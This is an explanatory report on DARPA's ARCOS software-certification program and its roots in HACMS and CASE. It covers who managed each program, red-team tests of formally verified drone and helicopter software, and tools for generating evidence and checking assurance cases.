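# Who ran DARPA's ARCOS program, and how it grew out of HACMS and CASE

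## What was ARCOS, and who ran it?

ARCOS, or Automated Rapid Certification Of Software, was a research program of DARPA, the US Department of Defense's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. DARPA announced it in May 2019, hoping to automate much of the military's work of deciding whether software is safe enough to use. Raymond Richards, an engineer from the avionics company Rockwell Collins, started the program. William "Brad" Martin of the National Security Agency (NSA) had taken it over by May 2022. Before ARCOS, Richards had finished a related program, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which used mathematical proof to rid vehicle software of whole classes of bugs. He had also started another, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), which worked on designing systems that keep running through a cyberattack.

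### DARPA and its program managers

The US government set up DARPA in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. Its task, according to DARPA's *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (2024), is to prevent technological surprise, and its 2024 budget was $4.1 billion. The agency pays companies, universities and laboratories, which it calls performers, to do the research. HACMS, CASE and ARCOS all belonged to the Information Innovation Office (I2O), which dealt with computing and was one of DARPA's six technical offices. DARPA has since renamed the office the Information Processing Techniques Office, restoring an older name (DARPA, 2026).

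Program managers have a great deal of say over what DARPA does. Kathleen Fisher, the computer scientist who founded HACMS, described the job from experience in *Serving as a DARPA PM* (Fisher, 2021). A new manager usually arrives with an idea for a program and develops it by answering a standard list of questions, such as how people do the thing today, what the project will cost, and what "exams" would show that it had worked. The manager then has thirty minutes to pitch the idea to DARPA's leaders and another thirty to answer their questions. If they approve, the manager writes the public call for proposals, chooses the performers with help from a committee of government experts, and follows the work through site visits and meetings, looking for teams that need help and approaches no longer worth pursuing. Roughly a hundred managers oversee thousands of researchers.

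DARPA program managers stay no longer than six years. Their badges have expiration dates, and according to DARPA's *I2O Proposers Q&A* (2024), so do the badges of everyone else at the agency with decision authority. Fisher thinks this gives managers a sense of urgency and keeps them from building empires. A program of four or five years can also easily continue after the person who proposed it has left. HACMS appears to have had three managers, and ARCOS had at least two.

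### Certification, evidence and proof

DARPA's *ARCOS* page defines certification as the process of determining that a software system's risk is acceptable. Before a helicopter flies with new navigation software, for example, somebody has to accept the risk that the software will fail in the air. Richards pointed out in DARPA's *Expediting Software Certification for Military Systems, Platforms* (2019) that certifying a subsystem for one platform does not certify it for all, so evaluators have to reassess the same component when it is used in another aircraft. GE (2022), whose research arm was an ARCOS performer, said that recertifying modest code changes can take up to a year and cost up to $5 million.

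The evaluators read assurance evidence, which consists of test results, analyses, reviews, proofs and other records offered to show that the software meets its requirements. One item might be a checking tool's report that a flight program never uses ground speed where it needs airspeed. There can be a lot of it. DO-178C, the civil aviation standard for software, has around 71 objectives, and a developer must meet all or some of them depending on how dangerous a failure would be.

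An assurance case is a structured argument for why the evidence about a piece of software is reason to believe it is safe. It links a claim about the system, through smaller claims, to the evidence for each. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) reports on an ARCOS project that tried out its methods on a fail-safe module for ArduCopter, an open-source autopilot for small drones. A case for such a module might claim that the drone responds safely to a low battery, break this into the claims that the requirements cover every battery state and that the code follows the requirements, and support both with analyses and test results. Shankar and colleagues want the argument written down so that it is easy to challenge. They call an assurance case "efficient" when a skeptical reviewer can find its flaws by examining one step at a time, without testing the finished system.

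Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying software and proving, usually with a machine checking the proof, that it has the stated properties. HACMS researchers proved that a quadcopter would ignore all forged commands, whereas testing could only have shown that it ignored the ones they tried. As Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) explain in *The HACMS program*, such a result applies only if its assumptions hold. HACMS, for instance, assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

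ARCOS was an attempt to bring these things together. When DARPA announced it, evaluators did most certification by hand, reading through documents and making judgments shaped by their own expertise and biases. They also had no principled way to judge components separately and combine the results, which is called composition. DARPA wanted tools to generate evidence, organize it and track its origin, and build and assess assurance cases, so that human certifiers could decide faster. It planned three phases, moving from a single software module to a set of interacting modules and then to a realistic military system. The performers included the DesCert team, from SRI International, Honeywell and the University of Washington, and a team with a $10.5 million project, led by GE Research with GE Aviation Systems, Guardtime Federal and Galois, which specializes in formal methods. Work was still under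 way in June 2024, when C4ISRNET's *DARPA sees automated tools helping streamline software certification* (2024) covered a talk on the subject. The exact end date is unclear, but Vanderbilt University's *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open*, an undated notice about a website for the program's tools, refers to ARCOS in the past tense.

### The people in charge

Fisher was a program manager from 2011 to 2014, on leave from Tufts University. By her own account, she conceived HACMS, persuaded DARPA to fund it, selected the researchers, and managed the first half of what became a four-and-a-half-year, $80 million program. ACM SIGAda's *HILT 2012* conference page also lists her as the HACMS manager.

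Her successor seems to have been John Launchbury, the founder of Galois. The company announced that he would join I2O that summer and oversee the existing HACMS program, along with a program on encrypted computation. An archived DARPA staff page dates his arrival to July 2014 and his promotion to director of I2O to September 2015. The announcement is weaker evidence than a record of him running HACMS would be, but he also co-wrote the 2017 paper on HACMS with Fisher and Richards, so the plan probably went ahead. He probably ran the program for a year or more before Richards took it over. It is less clear who ran it in the few months between Launchbury's promotion and Richards's arrival.

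Richards joined DARPA in January 2016, according to the biography that Daly (2018) published with an interview for the security site Active Cyber. He had led a research group at Rockwell Collins's Advanced Technology Center. In a slide from *Foundational and Translational Research and Development*, Richards (2020) summarizes that period, listing more than a decade leading a formal methods team and formal analyses that supported two security certifications, one of a microprocessor for the NSA and one of a real-time operating system under the international Common Criteria scheme. He had also developed safety-critical software for airliners. Richards therefore knew certification from the applicant's side before he proposed to automate it, and that experience may have shaped ARCOS as much as anything he saw at DARPA.

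GovConWire, a trade news site, credits Richards with initiating CASE and ARCOS and with leading HACMS and Vetting Commodity IT Software and Firmware (VET) to completion. That fits the dates he gave Daly in December 2018, when he said that HACMS research had finished in 2017 and that CASE was five months old. The 2019 announcement of ARCOS quotes him as the program's spokesman, and he gave a keynote on ARCOS in September 2020, according to the schedule in HCSS's *The Twentieth Annual High Confidence Software and Systems Conference* (2020).

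ARCOS passed from Richards to Martin between September 2020 and May 2022, most likely around the end of 2021, possibly with another manager in between. The Org's *Raymond Richards*, a business directory entry, lists him as starting at the defense contractor Dynetics in November 2021, after nearly six years at DARPA. That would put his departure just short of the limit. Martin was still at the NSA in September 2020, as technical director of its Laboratory for Advanced Cybersecurity Research. On 9 May 2022, the Pentagon's operational testing office named him as project lead in DOT&E's *ARCOS* (2022).

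It is also unclear who was managing ARCOS when it closed. DARPA (2023) named Martin as manager of a newer program, Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS), which aimed to make proof tools usable by ordinary software engineers, but he may have kept managing ARCOS until it ended. Another possibility is Matthew Wilding, who joined DARPA in March 2022 to work on software engineering and critical system assurance. This is only a guess, because his DARPA biography, *Matthew Wilding*, does not list his programs.

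| Program | Dates | Program managers |
|---|---|---|
| HACMS | About 2012 to 2017 | Kathleen Fisher (until 2014), John Launchbury (probably from July 2014), Raymond Richards (to completion) |
| CASE | From mid-2018 | Raymond Richards (founder); successor unclear |
| ARCOS | Announced May 2019, still under way June 2024 | Raymond Richards (founder), William Martin (by May 2022); manager at the close unclear |
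| PROVERS | Under way by March 2023 | William Martin (in March 2023) |

The director of I2O oversaw the program managers. William Scherlis, a computer scientist from Carnegie Mellon University, became director in September 2019, according to Potomac Officers Club's *William Scherlis*. DARPA had announced ARCOS four months earlier. Fisher, who had founded HACMS, returned as deputy director in October 2021 and served until April 2022, according to Hertz Foundation's *Kathleen Fisher*, before becoming director. She ran the office while Martin managed ARCOS and PROVERS. In February 2026, Fisher left to head ARIA, a British research funding agency.

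### A small field

Many of these people worked for DARPA contractors before or after they worked for DARPA. Galois and Rockwell Collins both built tools for HACMS. Launchbury left Galois for DARPA while HACMS was running and returned in 2017. Richards came from Rockwell Collins, and Wilding came from Collins Aerospace, which Rockwell Collins had by then become part of. The two had been colleagues at the company for over sixteen years. Collins also had a team on CASE, the program Richards started. Martin managed ARCOS while Galois was a partner in GE's project. He joined Galois in 2025 after nearly four decades with the NSA, according to Galois' *Brad Martin* page. Richards went from Dynetics to its parent company, Leidos, and in 2025 to RTX BBN, a research company with the same corporate parent as Collins Aerospace.

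They also knew one another outside the agency. The High Confidence Software and Systems Conference is an annual meeting on software that people's lives or secrets depend on. Six of the ten members of its 2020 steering committee were Fisher, Launchbury, Martin, Richards, Scherlis and Wilding. Only Richards and Scherlis were then at DARPA. A later list, CPS-VO's *Committee*, still includes all six, but shows Fisher, Martin and Wilding at DARPA, Richards at Leidos and Scherlis back at Carnegie Mellon.

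None of this is very surprising, given how few people work in the field. The HACMS paper cites a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts worldwide, and an agency that has to replace its managers every few years, and wants people able to judge this kind of work, will keep drawing on the same groups. This complicates Fisher's case for term limits. She argues that a departing manager makes room for a fresh perspective, but here the newcomers had often spent years talking to the people they replaced. This helps explain how DARPA could pursue similar ideas through several programs without an overall plan. It does not establish that ARCOS used HACMS's tools or depended on its results.

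The same closeness raises a question about independence, because program managers help choose the performers and judge their progress, and in these programs the performers included managers' past and future employers. That is not evidence of improper conduct. Government experts outside the program sit on the selection panels, and HACMS paid professional penetration testers to attack its vehicles. But the published biographies do not record whether anyone stepped aside from decisions about a particular company, so outsiders cannot tell how DARPA handled possible conflicts of interest.

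It also affects how far to trust accounts of the programs' success, because many come from people who ran them. Three people who managed HACMS wrote its best-known paper. In 2023, when Fisher was directing I2O, DARPA itself gave HACMS the "Game Changer" award for the most influential program of the decade (mentioned on SXSW London's *Kathleen Fisher* page). These sources are well informed, and there is no particular reason to think them wrong, but claims about influence deserve more confidence when they can be checked against something else, such as an attack test, published code, or a user who had no part in the program.

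## What did HACMS and CASE show could be done?

DARPA paid professional hackers to attack the HACMS vehicles before and after researchers rebuilt their software, which makes HACMS easier to judge than many research programs. The hackers took over the vehicles easily before the rebuild and mostly failed afterward. CASE followed from that result, and its researchers tried to turn the HACMS methods into tools that aerospace engineers could use while still designing a system.

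### The HACMS experiment

The HACMS researchers assumed an attacker who had no physical access to the vehicle but knew everything about it, including its design and all its source code. Fisher and colleagues explain that they focused on remote attacks because one attacker can launch them against many vehicles at once. Few real attackers have the full source code, so the test was harsh in that respect, but it was lenient in excluding hardware flaws and attackers with physical access.

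An air team and a ground team each worked on two vehicles, one that every researcher could study and one restricted to people with connections to its owner. The air team had a hobby quadcopter, which it rebuilt as the "SMACCMcopter", and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. Researchers tried their techniques on the quadcopter, and Boeing engineers then applied them to the helicopter. The *SMACCM* project page from Trustworthy Systems, an Australian research group on the air team, puts the cost of the air project at $18 million over four and a half years. The ground team had a robot and a self-driving army heavy equipment transporter.

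The attackers, known as the Red Team, came from Draper Laboratory, the security company Assured Information Security and Oxford University. They started with six weeks of unrestricted access to the unmodified vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, tell it to ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and then fly the quadcopter themselves. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues) reports that they got into the Little Bird helicopter within an hour, through configuration and memory problems in third-party components. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) adds that they could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

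HACMS then ran in three phases of 18 months. At the end of each phase, the Red Team checked that the rebuilt vehicles still did their jobs and tried again to break in. The first rebuilt quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. Its builders had proved that the software was memory safe, which rules out buffer overflows and similar bugs that hackers use to run their own code. They had also proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or not properly authenticated, and that any proper message it received would eventually reach the motor controller, although jamming could still stop messages from arriving. The Red Team spent six weeks with the source code and could not find a way in by radio. The new quadcopter did less than the old one, with only about 80% of the GPS waypoint navigation in place.

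The second phase produced the most informative test. Engineers can rarely replace all the software on a military vehicle, so the air team put an unverified camera program, running on Linux, on the same computer as the security-critical code. A small operating system kernel, seL4, kept the two in separate partitions. The researchers then gave the Red Team root access to the Linux partition, which let the attackers run any code there with administrator privileges. Six weeks later, the attackers could wreck the camera program but could not get out of its partition or disrupt the vehicle in any other way. This matters because hackers often enter a system through an unimportant part and work their way to the rest. With this separation, a vehicle can keep flying even if bugs in its less important software let an attacker in.

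In the last phase, the researchers also considered dishonest maintenance workers and suppliers. The Little Bird stored flight data on a USB drive, and the Red Team built a virus to enter through the USB port, as described in Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). In another attack, malicious camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. The attacks damaged some subsystems, but the helicopter could still fly safely.

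### How the pieces fitted together

A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls every other program's access to memory and devices. Under seL4, a program can use a piece of memory or send a message to another program only if it holds a capability, a token granting that right. The kernel's developers proved that no program can gain rights beyond those in the system's access policy, or change data that the policy puts off limits. This is why root access did not help the Red Team much. It made them administrators of Linux, which was itself just a program running on seL4.

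Separating programs only helps if engineers put the right things in each partition and connect them properly. The air team described the design in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL). An AADL model specifies a system's processors, programs and connections precisely enough for other tools to analyze, but omits the code inside each program.

One of those tools was AGREE, the Assume Guarantee Reasoning Environment, which checks whether components will behave properly together. Engineers write a contract for each component that states assumptions about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. Cofer (2022), in *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering*, gives a small example. Components A and B both accept inputs below 20. A's output is less than twice its input, and B's output is less than its input plus 15. Component C adds two numbers. The engineers want to show that if the system's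 input is below 10, its output will be below 50.

Suppose A feeds B, C adds their outputs, and all values are whole numbers. A then receives at most 9 and outputs at most 17, which B can accept. B outputs at most 31, so C's total is at most 48. AGREE automates this reasoning without analyzing the components' internals, and produces a counterexample if a guarantee can fail. This makes it practical to analyze a large system one layer at a time. But someone still has to show by other means that A's code outputs less than twice its input.

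Much of the critical code on the two aircraft was written in Ivory, a programming language that Galois designed for memory safety. For example, Ivory has no pointer arithmetic, and all its arrays have a fixed length. These restrictions prevent many crashes and break-ins, but a programmer can still write the wrong formula in Ivory. "High-assurance code" in HACMS therefore did not always mean code that had been proved correct.

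Another tool, Resolute, built assurance cases from the AADL model. For example, it split the claim that the aircraft executes only unmodified commands from the ground station into a claim about the encryption and a claim about the route that messages take. It then followed the connections in the model to check that every command went through the decryption component before anything acted on it. If an engineer later added a connection that bypassed decryption, the claim would fail. A tool named Trusted Build generated the operating system settings and the connecting code directly from the model, so that the software on the aircraft would have the same connections as the design, and seL4 enforced those connections.

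This chain had gaps. The researchers had not verified most of Trusted Build. The Little Bird's flight control computer ran VxWorks, an unverified commercial operating system, which the team accepted because the mission computer, running seL4, stood between it and the outside world. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the link between their proofs and the security of the whole aircraft remained informal, and that their proofs about seL4 do not cover timing channels, where a program leaks information through how long its operations take.

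The method worked on an existing aircraft, which may be its most useful feature. Boeing's engineers first moved the old mission software, unchanged, into a virtual machine on top of seL4, which added no security by itself. They then split the software among several partitions with limited connections between them, and rewrote the critical parts as small programs running directly on seL4. They left the camera software in its virtual machine. Launchbury called the process a "seismic security retrofit", after the strengthening of old buildings against earthquakes.

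### What the seL4 proof cost

seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code, and the proof that this code matches its specification took about 480,000 lines. Its developers estimate that they spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct, and another nine improving the tools they needed for the proof. The kernel was still fast. It could pass a message in 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a similar unverified kernel.

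The Little Bird's original mission software had 87,000 lines of C++. At the same rate, a proof for all of it would have taken over four million lines and almost a century of one person's work. This is a rough estimate, because some code is much easier to verify than a kernel, but it shows why the HACMS researchers did not try to verify everything. They used a labor-intensive proof about one small program to protect a lot of software that took less work to produce. That proof already existed when HACMS began, and Fisher and her co-authors write that it was crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the program. The $80 million HACMS budget therefore leaves out much of the work that made the results possible.

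### The "never hacked" claim

DARPA's *HACMS*, a later case study, says that the system "has yet to be successfully hacked". DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) repeats this and also claims that a proof of what software does and does not do "implies someone cannot hack it".

Some evidence for the claim comes from outside the program. In August 2021, DARPA let anyone at the hacking convention DEF CON attack the quadcopter, and Richards said nobody succeeded, according to Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. The article does not give the number of people who tried or the time they spent, and DARPA had disabled the quadcopter's ability to fly. Hackers could still break into the camera software, as the designers expected.

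The Red Team's conclusions are more mixed. Its final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the researchers with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack" but adds that vulnerabilities remained at the end. An aircraft could violate its geofence, the boundary its software was supposed to enforce. Attackers could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the designers had modeled its braking badly. Draper Laboratory classes both as weaknesses in specifications, meaning that the designers had not written down quite what they wanted. Communications weaknesses also remained, because DARPA had ruled much of that subject out of scope. Non-expert users sometimes thought the tools guaranteed more than they did.

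This is hard to reconcile with the statement by Cofer and colleagues that the Red Team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft, since geofencing was one of the functions the researchers had built. Perhaps they did not count a bad specification as an exploitable vulnerability. They also quote a narrower finding from the Red Team, that the verified components it assessed in the final phase had no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures. That finding is compatible with everything in Draper's report and is probably the fairest short summary of what HACMS achieved. Richards was similarly careful in his interview with Daly, saying "We do not claim that these systems are free from vulnerabilities" and claiming only that HACMS had removed a significant class of them.

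The accounts also differ about the in-flight test. In the three program managers' 2017 paper, the Red Team attacks the quadcopter from its camera partition while it is flying, and the Little Bird flies in a separate test, where the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. In DARPA's later case study, the Red Team attacks the Little Bird itself in flight, with two test pilots at the controls. The Little Bird was indeed attacked in flight. Klein and his co-authors date the attack to February 2017, in Arizona, but they mention one safety pilot, who did not touch the controls. The case study may have merged several flights.

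A bigger problem is that HACMS had no comparison group. The original quadcopter had no security at all, and Boeing had designed the Little Bird for safety rather than security. The researchers then added encryption, authentication and partitions as well as proofs, but nobody rebuilt a third aircraft using only ordinary good practice. The tests show that the whole package worked far better than what was there before, but not how much of the improvement came from formal methods. The root access test is the best evidence that the proofs mattered, because the attackers could only get further by getting past seL4.

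Even so, the results got attention. In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher credits them with prompting a clause in a US defense authorization act directing the Pentagon to study the methods. Researchers also tried the technology on satellites, tactical robots and other military systems, though some of these studies produced a report rather than working software.

### CASE and the "shall not" problem

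CASE started from a difficulty that HACMS had already run into. Engineers usually write requirements as positive statements they can test. For example, they can check that a radio receives messages on a certain frequency by sending it one. But security requirements often describe what a system shall not do. As with the HACMS quadcopter, establishing that forged commands never reach the motors takes a proof rather than a test. Richards (2021), in *Formal Methods for Systems*, called cyber resiliency as a whole a property that testing cannot verify.

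Developers often dealt with this by hiring penetration testers once a system was nearly finished and patching the flaws they found. DARPA's *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering* calls such methods "generally ineffective". They are also expensive, because flaws found late require redesigning finished work.

CASE aimed to make systems resilient to cyberattacks. Collins Aerospace's *Cyber Resilient Architectural Patterns* (2019) compares this resiliency to the way safety-critical systems tolerate random faults, recovering and continuing their mission. Richards told Daly that CASE assumed attackers could and would compromise software. He preferred to prove security properties during design, but where that was impossible, the system would have to detect a violation while running and recover from it. This approach also applied to old software that nobody could realistically verify. Engineers could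 isolate it, check what went in and out, and watch for bad behavior.

Richards divided the work between his two programs, with CASE covering design and HACMS covering implementation. He imagined engineers using CASE tools to work out each component's requirements and HACMS tools to turn those requirements into code. But the best-documented CASE project also generated code and ran it on seL4. Its leader, Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace, had also worked on HACMS, and described the goal as making the HACMS approach "repeatable, scalable, more incremental". Martin used the same words for CASE in a 2022 presentation, *Secure, Adaptable, Resilient, and Capable Systems (SARC)*.

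### How BriefCASE worked

The Collins team's BriefCASE tools took an engineer from an AADL model to running software. Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2022) explain them in *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* with the example of a surveillance drone. The drone's original mission computer had four software components: a radio link, a mission planner, a flight-path manager and a connection to the flight computer. The planner was old software running on Linux.

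The engineer begins by running two tools, GearCASE and DCRYPPS, that search the model for likely vulnerabilities and suggest requirements. Charles River Analytics developed GearCASE under a four-year contract worth $3.2 million. The engineer can reject a suggestion but has to give a reason, which BriefCASE records. For the drone, the analysis identified the ground station and the mission planner as the main sources of attack, and the team added seven requirements. One required the drone to accept only well-formed messages from the ground.

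The engineer then chooses changes to the design from a menu, and BriefCASE makes them in the model. For the drone, these included:

- filters, which block malformed messages to and from the planner;
- monitors, which raise an alert if the planner stops responding or produces a route through a forbidden area;
- attestation, which checks whether the ground station is running trustworthy software before the drone accepts its messages;
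- a virtual machine on seL4, which isolates the old planner without changing its code.

AGREE checks that the contracts of all these components fit together. Another tool, SPLAT, generates the code for the filters and monitors from their contracts and proves that the finished program has the same meaning as the contracts, down to the instructions the processor runs. This closes part of the gap that AGREE leaves open. However, SPLAT generates code in a language that sometimes pauses to clean up memory, which could be a problem on aircraft where timing must be strictly predictable. A third tool, HAMR, generates the code that connects the components, and a further proof checks that the resulting seL4 configuration has every connection in the model and no others.

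Resolute updates the assurance case as the design changes. When an engineer adds a filter, for instance, Resolute checks for evidence that the code meets its contract, that the filter is still connected in the right place, that no route bypasses it, and that AGREE has verified its specification. If someone later deletes the filter, the argument no longer holds, and the engineers can see why.

### Trying the tools on helicopter avionics

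The Collins researchers ran the hardened drone software on a small computer board and reported that it withstood various cyberattacks. Their larger demonstration, in Huntsville, Alabama, in December 2021, used the avionics of the CH-47F Chinook, a military transport helicopter. The task was to let pilots and soldiers connect wireless tablets, which would show nearby air traffic, without giving attackers a new way into the cockpit systems.

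Collins gave most of the work to product engineers with no experience with formal methods. They modeled the existing avionics, added the wireless network, ran the analysis tools and used BriefCASE to harden the result. In the new design, a spare processing module running seL4 sat between the tablets and the rest of the avionics. It filtered messages, checked each tablet's software before letting the tablet connect, and looked for fake aircraft in the traffic data. The attacks in the demonstration included malicious code on a tablet, which the system was designed to block, and fake aircraft, which it was designed to flag.

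The engineers finished on time and within budget, which is good evidence that people outside a research group could use the tools. But the researchers helped them write the specifications, and the engineers had to write some networking components by hand because BriefCASE could not generate them. The monitoring software also needed more processing time than they first estimated.

The evidence about security is weaker for CASE than for HACMS. Cofer and colleagues do not report a long attack by an independent team with the source code, or how many attacks succeeded and failed. The seL4 developers had not yet updated their proofs for the processor used in the demonstration, so the kernel there was not fully verified, although the Collins team expected the differences to be minor. The demonstration was also a proof of concept in a laboratory. BriefCASE could produce an assurance case for the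 design, but the team said that using assurance cases to satisfy aviation standards was a question for "separate research programs".

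## How did ARCOS try to turn evidence into certification decisions?

The ARCOS research teams built tools to produce evidence, track it and check arguments, and they connected some of these tools. But they published few measurements of how much time the tools saved.

### Why certification was slow

DARPA also blamed vague criteria, in addition to the reliance on manual review and the lack of composition. Evaluators had to guess what the criteria were meant to say, so two of them could reach different verdicts on the same software. The amount of evidence could also overwhelm them, making their reviews slow or superficial.

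DARPA wanted evaluators to assess a component once and use the result as evidence for every aircraft that contained it. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for new test and measurement to determine system risk* (2019), DARPA hoped eventually to have something like an app store, where the military could add apps to an aircraft for a particular mission and quickly assess the combination.

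Richards argues in *Formal Methods at Scale*, an undated paper from his time at DARPA, that contractors also had little financial reason to adopt better methods. A company that sells consumer products can spread the cost of a new engineering tool over years of sales. A defense contractor usually cannot, because the government pays for development and then buys the product at a price that allows a reasonable profit. The tool has to pay for itself during development and be a better use of money than, say, research into a new capability. The contractor must also retrain its engineers and change processes it considers a competitive advantage.

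The main benefit of formal methods, finding flaws early, is also hard to measure. Richards writes that a flaw in a fielded system costs 300 to 1,000 times as much to fix as one found at the earliest stage of design. But when engineers find a flaw early, nobody can know what it would have cost later. Companies had therefore adopted formal methods mostly for narrow tasks such as generating test cases, where they can count the hours saved.

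Richards wanted the government to fund research and pilot projects, and to revise certification criteria so that formal analysis counted as evidence. A contractor that could submit a proof instead of some required tests would save a measurable amount of money. ARCOS could make such evidence easier to use, but new tools alone would not change the criteria.

### How DARPA divided the work

DARPA planned two phases of 18 months and a final one of 12 months, with four technical areas:

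- evidence generation, to produce evidence about new and old software;
- evidence curation, to store all the evidence in a common form, along with its origin;
- assurance generation, to build assurance cases automatically and assess them;
- quantitative assessment, to supply increasingly difficult software and measure how well the other teams' tools handled it.

The company doing the quantitative assessment could not work in any other area, so it would not be grading its own tools. Other companies could work in more than one area, as Honeywell and SRI did on DesCert, which generated evidence, and CLARISSA, which assessed arguments. AFCEA's *Honeywell is Supporting AFRL Automated Reasoning Software Assurance* puts the CLARISSA contract at about $7.8 million. GrammaTech (2020), a software analysis company, announced a $7.6 million award to produce evidence that certifiers could trace and combine.

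ARCOS accepted four types of evidence: tests, simulation and emulation, mathematical or other analysis, and quality assurance records.

### A small assurance case

This fictional example shows what the tools had to do. A company claims that its drone ignores unauthenticated commands, which lack a valid code computed from a secret key. The company supports this claim with four smaller ones, and later replaces the drone's radio.

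| Smaller claim | Support | After the company replaces the radio |
|---|---|---|
| A filter discards every command without a valid code | Proof about the filter's code | Keep the proof, but check that the new radio delivers messages in the form it assumes |
| Every command passes through the filter before reaching the motors | Analysis of the design model | Repeat, because the new radio may have other connections |
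| The assembled drone rejects forged commands | Test with 10,000 forged messages | Repeat, because the test used the old radio |
| Only the operator has the key | Assumption, backed by a review of how staff handle keys | Review again if the new radio stores the key |

The test is still useful alongside the proof, because it runs on the real hardware. If an attacker steals the key, the drone will obey the attacker even though the proof is correct and the test results are accurate.

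The company saves the most work on the filter because it does not have to prove the code correct again. To know that it can skip this proof, it needs a record of which evidence depends on the radio and which assumptions each proof makes.

### Producing the evidence

The DesCert team wanted engineers to develop the evidence along with the software. Engineers write requirements in CLEAR, a restricted form of English with a precise meaning. For example, one requirement might be that a thermostat turns on the heat when it is off and the room falls below a certain temperature. The Text2Test tool checks the requirements for gaps and conflicts, then generates tests, including some at the exact temperature where the behavior should change.

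Text2Test also turns the requirements into a mathematical model, and another tool, Sally, checks whether the model always has the desired properties. Varadarajan (2024) explains in *Property-Driven Continuous Assurance of Software Designs* that this model stands in for the finished program. Sally may prove that the requirements never allow the heater to be off in a cold room, but the team still needs tests or other analysis to show that the code follows the requirements.

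Other tools examine the code directly. For instance, programmers can label data as encrypted or unencrypted, and a checker will reject a program that sends unencrypted data over a public channel. Ordinary programming languages usually treat both as strings of bytes, so they would not detect the mistake.

Some properties depend on timing. Shankar and colleagues give the example of a thermometer that takes ten readings a second, each of which can take up to a tenth of a second to reach the thermostat. The thermostat acts twice a second, so the heater might come on about 0.7 seconds after the room becomes too cold (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5).

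If the room never cools by more than 0.1 degrees a second, it will lose at most 0.07 degrees during the delay. The thermostat must therefore turn on the heat at least 0.07 degrees above the minimum, plus a margin for thermometer error. DesCert's architecture tool, Radler, comes with proved formulas for limits on such delays. But the cooling rate is an assumption about the room. If someone opens a window on a cold day, the room could cool faster than assumed and get too cold, even though the software is working as designed.

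A complete argument about a drone also needs assumptions about the wind, the sensors, the motors and the operator. In its first phase, DesCert dealt mainly with the software requirements and left most of these assumptions to be modeled later.

### Keeping track of it

GE's team built the Rapid Assurance Curation Kit (RACK), a database with a common vocabulary for requirements, components, tests and other evidence, and for the connections between them. The original files can stay outside the database. In the fictional drone example, the company could use RACK to list every test that involved the old radio.

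Kit Siu, who led the project with Abha Moitra, gave other examples in Nextgov's *Software Certification Could Get A Little Simpler Under Evolving DARPA Project* (2022). An engineer could ask which parts of the system had no successful tests, or where the evidence was weak. Much of the information was in ordinary documents, so the team also used language-processing software to extract it and add it to the database.

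RACK's users also need to know whether they can trust the records. Galois worked on estimating how much to trust a piece of data, based on where it came from, who had handled it and when it had changed. Guardtime Federal contributed a cryptographic method for detecting alterations. This can show that nobody has tampered with a test report, but the test itself may still have been bad.

GE estimated that recertifying a modest change takes a year and costs $5 million, but it did not name an aircraft or explain the calculation in its press release. Siu hoped that engineers could eventually propose a change in the morning and have "approval for flight by lunchtime", but this was a best case that the team had not achieved. The RACK database can make evidence easier to find, but engineers still have to run the tests and officials have to agree to the result.

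### Checking the argument

The CLARISSA team included Honeywell, SRI, the University of Texas at Dallas and Adelard, a British company that makes software for writing assurance cases. Its method came from *Assurance 2.0* (2020), in which Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and John Rushby of SRI try to make assurance cases more rigorous. They want each step to be deductive wherever possible, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. Where a step can't be deductive, the person writing the case has to acknowledge the gap.

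*CLARISSA* (Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes valid arguments, whose steps fit together and whose conclusions follow from their premises, from sound ones, whose premises are also true. Software can do much of the checking for validity, but human evaluators have to decide whether the evidence and reasoning are good enough for soundness.

The team tried this on ArduCopter, the open-source drone autopilot, with a case built around three claims: that the requirements captured what people wanted, that the software met them, and that it did nothing else with unacceptable effects. To let a computer analyze such a case, its author breaks each statement into an object, a property and an environment, such as "ArduCopter software", "fit for purpose" and "intended environment". CLARISSA translates the statements into a logic program and tries to derive the main claim from the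 evidence. If it fails, it shows which step is missing.

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes several other checks. The software can flag a contradiction if one part of a case claims that a system has no vulnerabilities and another mentions remaining security risks. It can also reject a claim about testing unless the evidence shows that the tests covered all the requirements, exercised the code thoroughly and passed. In the ArduCopter case, it found a security assessment that nobody had marked as complete.

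But an argument can pass all these checks and still rest on weak evidence or a false assumption. Shankar and colleagues cite the British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot air duct. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official inquiry concluded that a properly prepared one would have prevented the accident. Automation could make this problem worse if it helped companies produce poor but convincing arguments faster.

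CLARISSA's main answer was to make people look for "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence. A reviewer might point out that the fictional drone also accepts commands through a maintenance port. The company would then have to show that this is false, fix the problem, or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The objection and the response stay in the case so later reviewers can see them.

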